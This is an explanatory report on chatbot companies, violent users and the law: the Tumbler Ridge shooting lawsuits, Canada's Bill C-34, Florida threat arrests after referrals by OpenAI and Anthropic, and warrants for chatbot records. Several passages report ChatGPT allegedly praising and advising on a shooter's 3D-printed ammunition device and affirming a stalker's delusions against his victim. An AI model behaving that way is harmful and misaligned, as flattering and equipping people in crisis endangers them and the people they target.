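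OpenAI said in the letter that it would now refer the same account. That is a serious concession, because it means the facts available in June 2025 were enough to justify a referral under rules the company now considers reasonable. But OpenAI said this after it knew the outcome. A better test would give the June 2025 conversations to reviewers who don't know the outcome, mixed with other alarming conversations from users who never hurt anyone, and see which ones they refer.

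OpenAI had probably begun revising its criteria before the shooting, so it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence. O'Leary does not mention any such check, and it is not among the four commitments. Months-old conversations might not have met the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act. Still, reviewing old bans would have taken little effort, and it could have prompted a search for new accounts belonging to the same people.

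In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter expressing regret that the company had not alerted the authorities, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to call the police is now a question for the courts.

### The duty the lawsuits allege

Victims' families, survivors and witnesses have sued OpenAI and Altman in California, where the company has its headquarters. A school district has also sued. British Columbia filed its own case in federal court in San Francisco on September 21, 2026, and has said any money it wins will go toward supporting the community, including building a new school.

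The province accuses OpenAI of negligence. To prove negligence, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused harm. The duty is the hardest part to show here, because the law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime.

One well-known exception comes from California. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a psychotherapist who recognizes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI was in a similar position because it had read the user's private thoughts and judged them dangerous enough for a ban. OpenAI could reply that it is not a therapist, that it has hundreds of millions of users, and that its reviewers had found no credible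 plan. A court would have to extend the therapist's duty a long way to cover a software company, though not as far for OpenAI, which had people review the account, as for a company that had noticed nothing.

The cases concern ChatGPT's safety as well as OpenAI's failure to call the police. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when its protections were inadequate, and that the chatbot tended to validate users in crisis. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) describes a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made with a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it. If a court decided that OpenAI had no duty to warn, the plaintiffs could still argue that ChatGPT had made Van Rootselaar more dangerous.

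So far OpenAI has mainly contested where the cases should be heard. In September it asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims so they could proceed in British Columbia. It argued that the shooting involves the province's policing, mental health care, gun regulation and schools, and that a court there could more easily compel witnesses to testify and obtain records. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, answered that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the user. Both points are reasonable, since the evidence about what OpenAI knew is mostly in California and the evidence about what the police would have done with a warning is mostly in British Columbia.

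Sharma's party has since lost power. In November she called on the incoming Conservative premier, Lorne Doerkson, to confirm that the province would continue the lawsuit. The province was still part of the case in early December, when it opposed OpenAI's attempt to keep the conversations secret.

### The fight over the chat logs

British Columbia asked OpenAI for the shooter's conversations before suing, and Sharma said the company refused. The province's information and privacy commissioner then ordered OpenAI in September to hand over records of the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT, as part of an investigation into how the system used personal data to produce its replies.

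In the California cases, OpenAI asked the court to seal the material, which would have kept it out of the public record. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley largely refused on December 3. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) and Infobae describe how she dealt with the company's three main arguments:

| OpenAI's reason for secrecy | Why the judge rejected it |
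|---|---|
| The RCMP is still investigating the shooting | The RCMP knew about the request and took no position on it |
| The Stored Communications Act protects users' messages | OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT |
| British Columbia's privacy law | OpenAI's reference to it was vague, and nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest |

The judge also noted that the press had already published many of the conversations. She allowed redactions of practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons, and of a name in the province's complaint. But she rejected the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

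On December 8, the parties must file versions of the complaints with the other redactions removed. The complete logs, which are in an exhibit, will take longer. The parties have seven days from the ruling to discuss which parts to redact and must file a joint motion two weeks after that. The ruling concerned secrecy and did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

Corley held only that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, or that it covers messages from the second account. If other courts go further and hold that the Act excludes chatbots, an AI provider could report a user who worried its reviewers even if they saw no emergency, subject to other laws and its own promises. OpenAI would lose a legal reason for keeping its reporting threshold high, and its users would lose some of their protection against disclosure.

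### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

British Columbia argues in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." That possibility is hard to dispute, but the claim that a call would probably have prevented the shooting needs more evidence.

The police already knew Van Rootselaar. Mint reports that, according to RCMP Deputy Commissioner Dwayne McDonald, officers had visited the family home several times over the years because of concerns about her mental health. They had apprehended her more than once for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act. Her firearms licence had lapsed. Police had seized guns from the home and later returned them.

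This history is the best reason to doubt the province's claim. The police knew about the mental health problems and the guns, and had intervened over both, yet the guns went back to the house. OpenAI's report would have added several days of violent conversations, which the company did not think contained a credible plan. Officers might have visited, listened to an explanation and left, as they may have done before. Even if a visit in June 2025 had worked, its effect would have had to last nearly eight months.

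The same history would also have made a referral more useful than one about an unknown user. McDonald described the earlier visits as responses to mental health concerns, so the officers may have worried mainly that she would harm herself. A report about gun violence against other people would have been a different kind of warning. The earlier seizure shows that police could remove weapons from that home when they thought they had grounds.

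A referral would have prevented the attack only if four things had happened: the report reached local officers who took it seriously, they found grounds to remove the guns or get her effective treatment, the intervention lasted until February, and she was unable to find another weapon. If each step had a 70 percent chance of success, an invented figure, the chance of all four would be about 24 percent. Each step would need a chance of about 84 percent for the total to reach one half. The steps are not independent, since an officer who takes a report seriously is also more likely to follow up, so the true figure could be higher. But a referral could be worthwhile and still be more likely to fail than to succeed.

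That distinction matters much less for deciding what OpenAI should have done than it does in court, where civil plaintiffs generally have to prove that the defendant's failure more likely than not made a difference. A one-in-four chance of saving eight lives would easily justify a phone call to the police. OpenAI's reviewers did not know those odds, and most users who describe violence to a chatbot never attack anyone. But some of the employees who discussed this account were worried enough to want the police involved, and that seems a good enough reason to have called.

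OpenAI may have had a better opportunity to act after June 2025, when Van Rootselaar returned on a second account. If its staff had recognized her, they would have had newer evidence about someone they had already banned. Mother Jones reported that the conversations about the 3D-printed device took place in the months before the shooting. Making a weapon part goes further than describing scenarios. If those conversations were on the second account, failing to recognize her may have mattered more than OpenAI's decision in June. The full logs should help settle this.

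### Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. Ministers have repeatedly cited Tumbler Ridge in support of it. The bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and impose duties on operators of social media platforms and chatbots. Its best-known provision would ban children under 16 from having social media accounts, except on platforms that earn an exemption.

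According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the bill would cover only publicly accessible AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can simulate a lasting relationship with the user. A system must also either meet a user threshold, which the government has yet to set, or be individually designated by the government. Companies that break the rules could face penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 percent of their global revenue, whichever is greater, and higher fines for offences.

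The provision closest to the Tumbler Ridge case is section 51 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), on crisis intervention. It applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets the user interact with a human.

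It is uncertain whether section 51 would have applied in June 2025. Van Rootselaar reportedly described scenarios involving gun violence, and a scenario is not necessarily an expression of intention. A company that treats violent role-play as fiction could conclude that the section does not cover it. If the section did apply, ChatGPT would have had to stop and point her to a crisis line, which might have helped, but only if she had contacted it. The police would have learned nothing unless someone at the crisis line alerted them.

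The bill does not require chatbot companies to report threats to the police. The closest provision, section 58, requires each company to give the Commission a digital safety plan. The plan must include the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide when to notify the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. A company could therefore have no such criteria and still comply. If it does notify the police, the plan must include the number of notifications, the name of each agency, and the circumstances.

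Those details would still be useful. OpenAI has not broken down its referrals by country, but under section 58 a regulator would at least know which agencies received them. The Commission could also compare companies and ask why one with millions of Canadian users had not notified anyone.

The bill leaves in place Canada's separate law requiring internet services to report child sexual abuse material. Canadian law would therefore keep the same division as US law.

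The government could go further through regulations, because section 52 would require chatbot companies to take any additional measures that regulations set out for users who express an intention to kill or injure someone. A duty to notify the police might fit within that wording, though companies could object that Parliament should impose such a duty openly. According to Mondaq, the bill wouldn't require companies to search proactively for harmful content. Complying with section 51 would still require some automated detection, because a chatbot can't interrupt an undetected threat.

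### The objections

British Columbia's main complaint is that the bill lacks a duty to report. Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that the province had asked for one after learning about OpenAI's decision. Sharma said Miller had told her the government wanted guidelines on what platforms must report. She still wanted the bill to pass quickly because of its protections for children.

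A guideline would be weaker than a statutory duty but easier to revise, which helps while nobody yet knows what threshold works. A sensible compromise would require companies to have written criteria and apply them, without setting one threshold for all of them. Removing "if any" from section 58 would be a small first step.

Academic critics have mostly attacked other parts of the bill. Evan Light, who studies technology and privacy at the University of Toronto, told Reuters he was shocked by how underdeveloped it was and said people could easily get around its restrictions. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa warned that the rules could push children from large platforms to smaller, riskier ones that Canada can't realistically block. Law professor Michael Geist objects in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that the bill leaves dozens of important questions to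 later regulations. He also argues that it would make millions of Canadians verify their age before the regulator could exempt any platform.

These critics were not answering British Columbia's demand, but a duty to report threats would raise similar questions about how much private conversation companies should examine, and about leaving the details to a regulator that does not exist yet. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights involved. A law that made companies pass users' conversations to the police would probably face a stronger challenge on that ground than the present bill, which mainly requires companies to intervene themselves and report to a regulator.

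The House of Commons debated the bill in October, and its heritage committee began hearings in November. As of December 5, the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports that Miller has said he is open to "reasonable" changes. The government has a majority, so it can decide which ones pass. Debate over amendments has centered on the age ban and the definition of hate speech, not on reports to the police.

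The bill still has to pass the remaining stages in the House and then the Senate. In June, officials estimated that this could take a year and that setting up the regulator would take another 18 months. On that schedule, the Commission would not be ready until about the end of 2028.

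## Reported threats that ended in arrest: Palm Beach and Lee County

Three months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI did report a user, a 25-year-old man from Palm Beach County, Florida, who had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. Deputies arrested him in May 2026, and he pleaded guilty in August. In September, Anthropic reported a woman in Lee County, also in Florida, for a threat she had typed to Claude. The case against the man was much stronger because he had also been sending threatening messages to his former girlfriend.

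### The Palm Beach case

The man was an analyst at Goldman Sachs, which later dismissed him, according to Gazeta News' *Homem da Flórida é denunciado ao FBI após relatar ao ChatGPT planos* (2026). In March he began telling ChatGPT about his breakup with a 21-year-old woman he had dated for about six months. At first he wrote about his jealousy and his hope of getting her back. Later he described plans to kidnap, rape and kill her, and to kill members of her family and then himself.

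According to court records described in IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*, he wrote about waiting for her in a gym parking lot with flowers and killing her if she rejected him. He claimed to have guns, and he set a deadline: "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month."

OpenAI might well have reported him on these details even under its stricter 2025 criteria, so his case is weak evidence of what the looser criteria add.

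The referral may have come late. IBTimes UK reports that he began threatening to kill her in March, but OpenAI seems to have alerted the FBI only in May. If he set the deadline in March, it had passed a month or more before anyone warned the woman. The news reports don't explain the gap. Perhaps OpenAI's software flagged the account only after a pattern built up over several weeks, or a reviewer first took the messages for venting after a breakup.

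Colton (2026), in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, reports that the sheriff's office called the material it received through the FBI an emergency disclosure. The deputies received two months of messages without ChatGPT's replies, and it is unclear whether OpenAI or the FBI removed the replies. Because the man pleaded guilty, no court had to consider what the replies might have shown.

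The woman had broken up with the man by phone because she was afraid of how he would react in person. After she blocked him, he kept contacting her from new numbers generated with apps. By the time deputies checked on her, she had saved screenshots of the messages, some of them sexual and threatening.

Some of the messages she saved were anonymous, so she might have struggled to prove who had sent them. Detectives compared them with the ChatGPT records and, as Colton reports, found details unique to the man, which helped connect him to the messages. The messages also showed that he was pursuing the woman he had described to ChatGPT, so the chats were much harder to explain as private fantasy.

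Prosecutors charged him with three felonies:

- aggravated stalking
- written threats to kill or do bodily injury
- unlawful use of a two-way communication device, which in Florida means using something like a phone to help commit a felony

Together the charges carried up to 25 years in prison. He spent two days in jail before posting $100,000 bail, and on August 13 he pleaded guilty to all three charges under a deal with prosecutors. The judge sentenced him to eight years of probation and withheld adjudication, meaning the court did not formally convict him despite his guilty plea. If he violates his probation, the court can still convict him and send him to prison.

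He must wear a GPS ankle monitor for the first two years. He must also complete a program for domestic abusers, have a mental health evaluation and any treatment it recommends, and stay away from the woman and from weapons. The judge said he accepted the deal only after the woman had agreed to it.

The man's lawyer said his client had no criminal record, was going through a difficult mental health episode and did not own any guns, despite what he had told ChatGPT. If he had no guns, he may have been less able to carry out a shooting than his messages suggested. But OpenAI had no way to check, and the woman had good reason to fear him either way.

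### The Lee County case

The Lee County case moved much faster. Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’* quotes two messages from the arrest report, which the local station WINK News had obtained. On September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs allegedly told Claude that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's". At 1:07 the next morning, a message from the same account read, in part, "This is 100% last chance I'm done. I got a new gun today."

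After Anthropic reported the messages, deputies detained the woman at her home without incident. Court records show a felony charge dated September 30, four days after the first message, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.

The court appointed a public defender and scheduled her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant usually enters a plea, for November 2. The news reports were published before that hearing, so they don't include a plea or verdict. They also don't mention whether deputies found a gun.

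She reportedly said she had been using Claude as a diary. The first message fits that explanation, since angry people write in diaries about things they would never do. The second is harder to interpret because "last chance" sounds like a warning to somebody, perhaps the sheriff's office, a person in her life, or Claude itself. The rest of the conversation might make this clear, but the news reports quote only these fragments.

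Her threat was specific and she claimed the same night to have a new gun, so Anthropic had little time to work out what she meant. Waiting for more messages would have been very risky. That makes the report to police easy to defend, but it doesn't mean she committed a felony.

### Other cases involving Claude

According to Tom's Hardware, her conversation is at least the third of its kind to reach police since August. One of the others led to an arrest in San Antonio, Texas. Police say that on August 11 a 22-year-old man asked "an Anthropic AI chat" about shooting at a nearby elementary school. The FBI alerted local police, who arrested him on a felony charge of making a terroristic threat. WBAP's *Man Arrested After AI Chats Detail Alleged Plan To ‘Shoot Up Kids’* (2026) lists his bail as $250,000.

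*As generative AI grows, so do concerns about criminal misuse* (Clayton, 2026) leaves it unclear how the FBI first learned of the threats, so this case may not have been a referral. Anthropic may have reported the threats, but someone who saw the man's screen could also have called the FBI. A case like this is easy to miscount as a referral because the story mentions both an AI chat and the FBI.

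The San Francisco user who claimed to own a rifle and threatened Anthropic's chief executive later said he had been joking, so Anthropic's referral may have been mistaken. A referral can be mistaken in several ways. A company may report the wrong person, for example when someone else has used the account. It may misread fiction or a joke as a plan. Or it may correctly report an alarming message from someone who would never have hurt anyone. If the man was joking, Anthropic misjudged his intentions, but reporting him was still reasonable because the company had no easy way to tell a joke about a rifle and a named target from a threat.

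Mistaken referrals are also much less likely than arrests to become public. An arrest usually produces a report that journalists can request, and a charge produces a court file. If an officer visits a user, hears a convincing explanation and leaves, there may be no public record, and the user may never tell anyone. The San Francisco case became known partly because the man spoke to a local news site. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's report on government requests leaves out the referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative.

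### A flagged account that OpenAI allegedly restored

In April 2026 a San Francisco woman sued OpenAI under the pseudonym Jane Doe, alleging that the company had reviewed her former boyfriend's account and restored his access even though he was dangerous. Her version of events comes mostly from her complaint.

According to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*, the man turned to ChatGPT to deal with their breakup in 2024. By August 2025 he believed he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that a powerful secret society was after him. ChatGPT allegedly assured him he was sane and portrayed Doe as manipulative. He used it to write dozens of pseudo-psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

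At some point OpenAI's systems flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it. The complaint, as summarized in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, alleges that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chat logs naming people he was targeting.

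If the complaint is accurate, the category of the flag may help explain the decision. A reviewer checking an account for weapons capable of mass killing might find only confused talk and conclude that the software was wrong. The reviewer may have been right about the weapons, but given a list of named people, should also have considered whether the user was a danger to them.

In November 2025, Doe sent OpenAI evidence of the abuse. The company allegedly called it "extremely serious and troubling" and promised to investigate, but she says she heard nothing more. By then OpenAI had the user's conversations and an account from the woman he was harassing, the same two kinds of evidence that detectives would later combine in Palm Beach. OpenAI is not known to have referred the case to the police.

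Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and a procedural error then led to his release. OpenAI suspended his account on April 8, the day before Doe sued. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until at least May 6.

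According to Bloomberg Government's paraphrase, OpenAI said it had acted when it was "first informed of the situation". That is hard to reconcile with the notice Doe says she sent five months earlier, unless "the situation" meant the man's release. The complaint gives only one side, and OpenAI's internal records may show that reviewers had better reasons than it suggests. But it alleges that OpenAI had two chances to refer him, and the second did not depend on software or on guessing whether his victim was real.

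The suit also faults OpenAI for failing to warn the people named in his chats. If the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI could not easily have shown Doe the conversations, because the Act's emergency exception allows disclosure of content only to the government. But OpenAI could have told the police, who could then have warned her, as deputies did in the Palm Beach case.

Doe's situation resembles others. In December 2025 a federal grand jury indicted a Pennsylvania man for stalking at least 11 women in several states, and ChatGPT had reportedly reinforced his delusions. Futurism counted at least ten cases in which a chatbot fed a user's fixation on another person, according to IBTimes UK. AI providers may therefore have more chances to prevent violence linked to breakups and obsessions than to prevent school shootings, and the likely victim in such cases is often easier to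 identify.

### Is it a crime to threaten someone only to a chatbot?

An AI provider's reviewers have to judge whether somebody is in danger, while a court hearing a threat case has to decide whether the defendant communicated a threat. A man who intends murder but tells only a chatbot may not have broken any law against threats. A teenager may have committed a felony by posting a threat online, even if it was empty.

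Florida used the same law, section 836.10, in both the Palm Beach and Lee County cases. According to *Felony or free speech* (McArthur, 2022), the law makes it a crime to send, post or transmit a written or electronic record containing a threat to kill or injure another person, if this is done "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". The law also covers threats of a mass shooting or terrorism, the part Lee County used. Business Today notes that the offense is a second-degree felony, for which Florida allows up to 15 years in prison.

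This wording does not require the threat to reach its target. Someone who types a message to Claude transmits it to Anthropic, where an employee may view it, as one did in the Lee County case. Tom's Hardware suggests that this could be enough to satisfy the wording.

That reading would make the law very broad. Company employees could also open an online diary or a draft email stored on the company's computers, so a violent diary entry could be a felony if written online but not if written in a paper notebook. A court might instead limit "another person" to someone the writer could expect to read the message. Florida courts are supposed to resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, which would help the woman.

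The First Amendment sets a second limit. It protects a lot of violent and offensive speech, but not "true threats", which are serious statements that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts when she blocked him. Colorado's courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, and the Supreme Court ruled that this test was not enough.

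Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant was at least reckless, meaning that he was aware others could regard his words as threatening violence and delivered them anyway. They don't have to prove that he wanted to frighten anyone or planned to carry out the threat. A defendant who never owned a gun can still be guilty, so the Palm Beach lawyer's point about guns was more useful at sentencing than as a defense.

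The recklessness test works well for messages to a person. The man in *Counterman* knew that someone was receiving his messages, so the argument was about how he understood their effect. A chatbot user may sincerely believe that nobody will ever read the conversation, and a user who believes that can hardly be aware that a reader might feel threatened. A more basic objection is that a statement meant for no human being isn't a threat at all, any more than a murderous thought is.

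Prosecutors could answer that users know staff may read their conversations and the company may contact the police, because AI providers disclose this in their published policies. But most people don't read these policies, and it would be harsh to base a felony on a document the defendant never opened. An earlier warning from the company, a previous ban for violence, or a message addressed to whoever might be reading would be better evidence of what the user knew. As news of arrests spreads, users will also find it harder to claim that they thought nobody was looking.

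On this test, the San Francisco man may have come closer to making a true threat than the woman in Lee County. He threatened Anthropic's chief executive on Anthropic's own service, so prosecutors could argue that he expected the company to see it. Yet she faces a felony charge, and he had not been arrested as of early September. Police may have believed he was joking, or authorities in San Francisco may be slower to charge people over words.

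Texas law is probably harder to apply to a private chat than Florida's. In Texas, a terroristic threat requires intent to cause a particular result, such as putting people in fear of serious injury or causing an emergency response. Prosecutors in San Antonio would have to show that the man intended such a result when he typed to a chatbot, and he presumably did not if he wanted to keep his plan secret.

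The Palm Beach plea leaves these questions open. The man admitted making written threats, but he had also sent threatening messages to the woman, and those could support the charge without what he wrote to ChatGPT. Because he pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether his words to the chatbot were a crime. The Lee County case would be a better test if the defendant's lawyer challenges the charge and prosecutors don't drop it or offer her a deal first.

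### Why evidence outside the chat matters

In Palm Beach, the chats were probably most useful as evidence of the man's intent. The Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that the First Amendment does not stop prosecutors from using someone's words to prove motive or intent, even if the words are not a crime. Aggravated stalking in Florida requires repeated harassment and a credible threat, and the woman's screenshots were direct evidence of both. The chats made it easier to show that he was serious and that he had sent the anonymous messages.

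Without evidence like this, prosecutors have few other charges available. Attempted murder requires a real step toward the killing, and describing a plan usually isn't one. Conspiracy requires an agreement with another person, and a chatbot isn't a person. Buying a gun is legal for most adults. A user can therefore describe a planned murder to a chatbot in detail, and police can find the threat credible, without there being a clear crime to charge.

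The Lee County case seems to have much less outside evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, the two messages are probably the basis for the charge. The case would be much stronger if deputies found a new gun or if the woman had threatened the sheriff's office elsewhere. The office she allegedly threatened also investigated her, so her lawyer has reason to look closely at how it handled the evidence.

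Her arrest is also weak evidence that a court would accept the charge, because police in Lee County were already using this law readily. By McArthur's count, they arrested at least two dozen children under it between the start of 2020 and late 2022. One of them was finishing fifth grade, and his family was fighting the charges in court.

None of this prevents an AI provider from making a referral. The emergency exception applies when someone is in danger, whether or not the user has committed a crime. Police can also step in when no crime has been committed. In Florida, they can take a person for an involuntary mental health examination if mental illness seems likely to lead to serious harm. They can also ask a judge for a risk protection order, which temporarily takes away a dangerous person's guns. A judge can issue a short-term order on reasonable cause and extend it for up to a year on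 stronger evidence.

These measures may suit many chatbot cases better than a felony charge. They depend on how dangerous the person is, so a court doesn't have to decide whether a diary entry to Claude counts as a threat. They can still do harm, because an involuntary examination is frightening and can follow from a bad joke. But a mistaken examination usually ends within days, while a mistaken felony charge can take months to resolve, and the person charged may lose a job even if prosecutors drop the case. Texas has no equivalent to Florida's gun orders, so police in San Antonio had fewer alternatives to arrest.

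## Warrants and subpoenas for chatbot records

In the Florida cases, police learned about a conversation from the AI provider. Police can also start with a suspect, or just a prompt, and demand the records from the provider. The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data came to light in October 2025, after a court in Maine unsealed it, as Brewster reported in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (2025).

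### The Maine warrant

Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, had been trying since 2019 to identify a person who ran or moderated at least 15 dark web forums, some of which contained CSAM. The forums had at least 300,000 users, according to heise's *US Agency Identifies Darknet Admin with ChatGPT Data*. They ran on Tor, software that hides a user's IP address, so agents could not trace an internet connection the way the detectives in Bucks County had.

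While talking with an undercover agent, the suspected administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers, which were harmless. He had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek. According to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, he had also received a comic poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump.

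In September 2025 the agency obtained a warrant for the user's records. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that the warrant specified the user by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, which he had typed "on about April 18, 2025", and by ChatGPT's replies. It required OpenAI to hand over identifying information for that month, including names, login credentials, IP addresses and a record of sessions. According to the Forbes report, investigators also wanted details of his other conversations and his payment data. Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* says that OpenAI apparently complied by providing an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

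The spreadsheet may not have mattered much, because the suspect had told the agent enough to identify him. He said that he had lived in Germany for seven years, that his father had served in Afghanistan, and that the military would not consider him because he was too overweight. Military recruiters told agents about an applicant who had been over the weight limit that summer and had since lost weight. Agents concluded that the administrator was a 36-year-old man who had worked at Ramstein Air Base in Germany, and the authorities charged him with conspiracy to promote and distribute abuse material.

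News reports disagree about what OpenAI contributed. The heise headline credits ChatGPT data with identifying him, but the article says investigators did not depend on it. Gizmodo reports that investigators never asked OpenAI for identifying information because they thought they already knew who he was. This account conflicts with the Congressional Research Service's description of the warrant, which is more detailed and probably more reliable. The agents may have asked OpenAI for his name at about the same time as they worked it out from his remarks.

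This was a reverse warrant, which police use to learn from a provider who did a particular thing, such as typing a certain prompt, rather than to get evidence about someone they already suspect. Reverse warrants worry privacy lawyers because many innocent people may have done the same thing. If police ask Google who searched for the address of a burned house, the results may include the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

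The Maine warrant carried little of that risk. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement*, notes that the affidavit, the sworn statement supporting the warrant, has five pages on ChatGPT's lengthy responses. Two accounts were very unlikely to have received the same ones. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, classify the warrant as targeted for much the same reason. Both "reverse" and "targeted" are defensible descriptions, since the agents searched in reverse but for one particular person they already had grounds to suspect.

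The first publicly known warrant to OpenAI was probably not the first it had received. OpenAI disclosed content in response to 16 demands in 2024, and its policy generally requires a warrant or the equivalent to do so. Those demands may have come from state or foreign authorities, or from federal investigations that are still under seal.

### Getting a known suspect's chats

In January 2026 the FBI obtained a warrant for an identified suspect's conversations with Grok. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* describes an affidavit accusing him of a campaign against the husband of a woman he worked out with. He allegedly reported the husband to the husband's employer as a child abuser, made shooting threats in the husband's name, and sent police to the couple's home with false emergency calls.

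Agents had searched the man's home and seized his devices, and he admitted to using AI. They found searches for Grok in a Chromebook's browser history, so they applied for a warrant for records from xAI. The company returned prompts that had generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the victim's wife. The browser history presumably would not have shown those prompts. The man is also accused of using Grok to write a complaint to the husband's employer.

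Police can sometimes get chatbot records from a suspect's phone instead of from the provider. Someone damaged 17 vehicles in a parking lot at Missouri State University early on August 28, 2025, according to court records cited by 97X, a radio station. Police arrested a student, who gave them his passcode and agreed to a search of his phone. The Independent's *Teenager allegedly incriminates himself via conversation with AI chat bot* reports that they found he had told ChatGPT about smashing windshields and asked whether he would go to jail. He faces a felony charge of property damage.

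When police read chats on a suspect's own phone, the AI provider receives no legal demand, so it has no chance to object and the case doesn't appear in its statistics on government requests. Police probably prefer to search the phone when they can get into it, because that is quicker than waiting for a company to answer and the phone may hold chats from several services.

The provider may still have records that are no longer on the phone, particularly chats the user has deleted. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs, including deleted chats and sessions users had marked as temporary. The court later scaled back the order, but Suarez and Mieczkowski note that OpenAI could still have to produce the logs it had already saved.

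A provider can face contempt proceedings if it doesn't search carefully for deleted records. In August 2025 a judge issued a warrant to Vercel, a company that hosts websites, for the contents of an account. The user deleted the account three days after Vercel received the warrant, before the company had acted on it. Vercel told the court that the records no longer existed, though they were still on its servers in a queue for deletion. The Justice Department brought contempt proceedings, which ended with Vercel admitting wrongdoing. The case did not involve a chatbot, but AI providers also let users delete accounts and may keep the data for a while afterwards.

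### Which demand gets which data

US authorities have several instruments, and the choice depends mainly on whether they want content or only account information.

| Instrument | What the authorities can get | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Basic account information, such as name, address, IP address and login history | Usually a prosecutor, grand jury or agency |
| Court order | More detailed non-content records | A judge |
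| Search warrant | Prompts, replies and files, as well as non-content data | A judge, on probable cause |
| Wiretap order | Messages as the user sends them | A federal district judge |
| Emergency request | Whatever the provider agrees to disclose | The provider decides |
| Preservation request | Nothing yet, but the provider keeps a copy | No judge |
| National security letter | Limited information about a user's identity | The FBI or another agency, without a judge |

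The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets the government demand content and non-content data for intelligence purposes. Companies may publish the number of national security demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives a range of 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025, for demands under the Act and national security letters combined.

Foreign police often have to request records through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which the US Justice Department takes the request to an American judge. But the UK and Australia have agreements that let their authorities go directly to a US company. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland get ChatGPT from an Irish company, and OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) commits that company to requiring an order authorized by an Irish judge. Police in other European countries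 must normally go through Irish legal channels.

### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

The rules for when a warrant is needed instead of a subpoena come largely from the Stored Communications Act, which Congress wrote for services that carry messages or store and process data. It is unclear how the Act applies to chatbots because their users are not writing to another person.

Pfefferkorn cites a March 2026 paper by two digital surveillance experts, Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who argue that the Act does not require a communication to involve a second person. They say Congress knew that people would upload data for their own use and defined "electronic communication" broadly enough to include it. Pfefferkorn adds that courts have treated traffic between a web browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though a computer is answering.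 They have also treated search queries as content. A prompt looks much like a long search query, and the reply also conveys the substance of the exchange.

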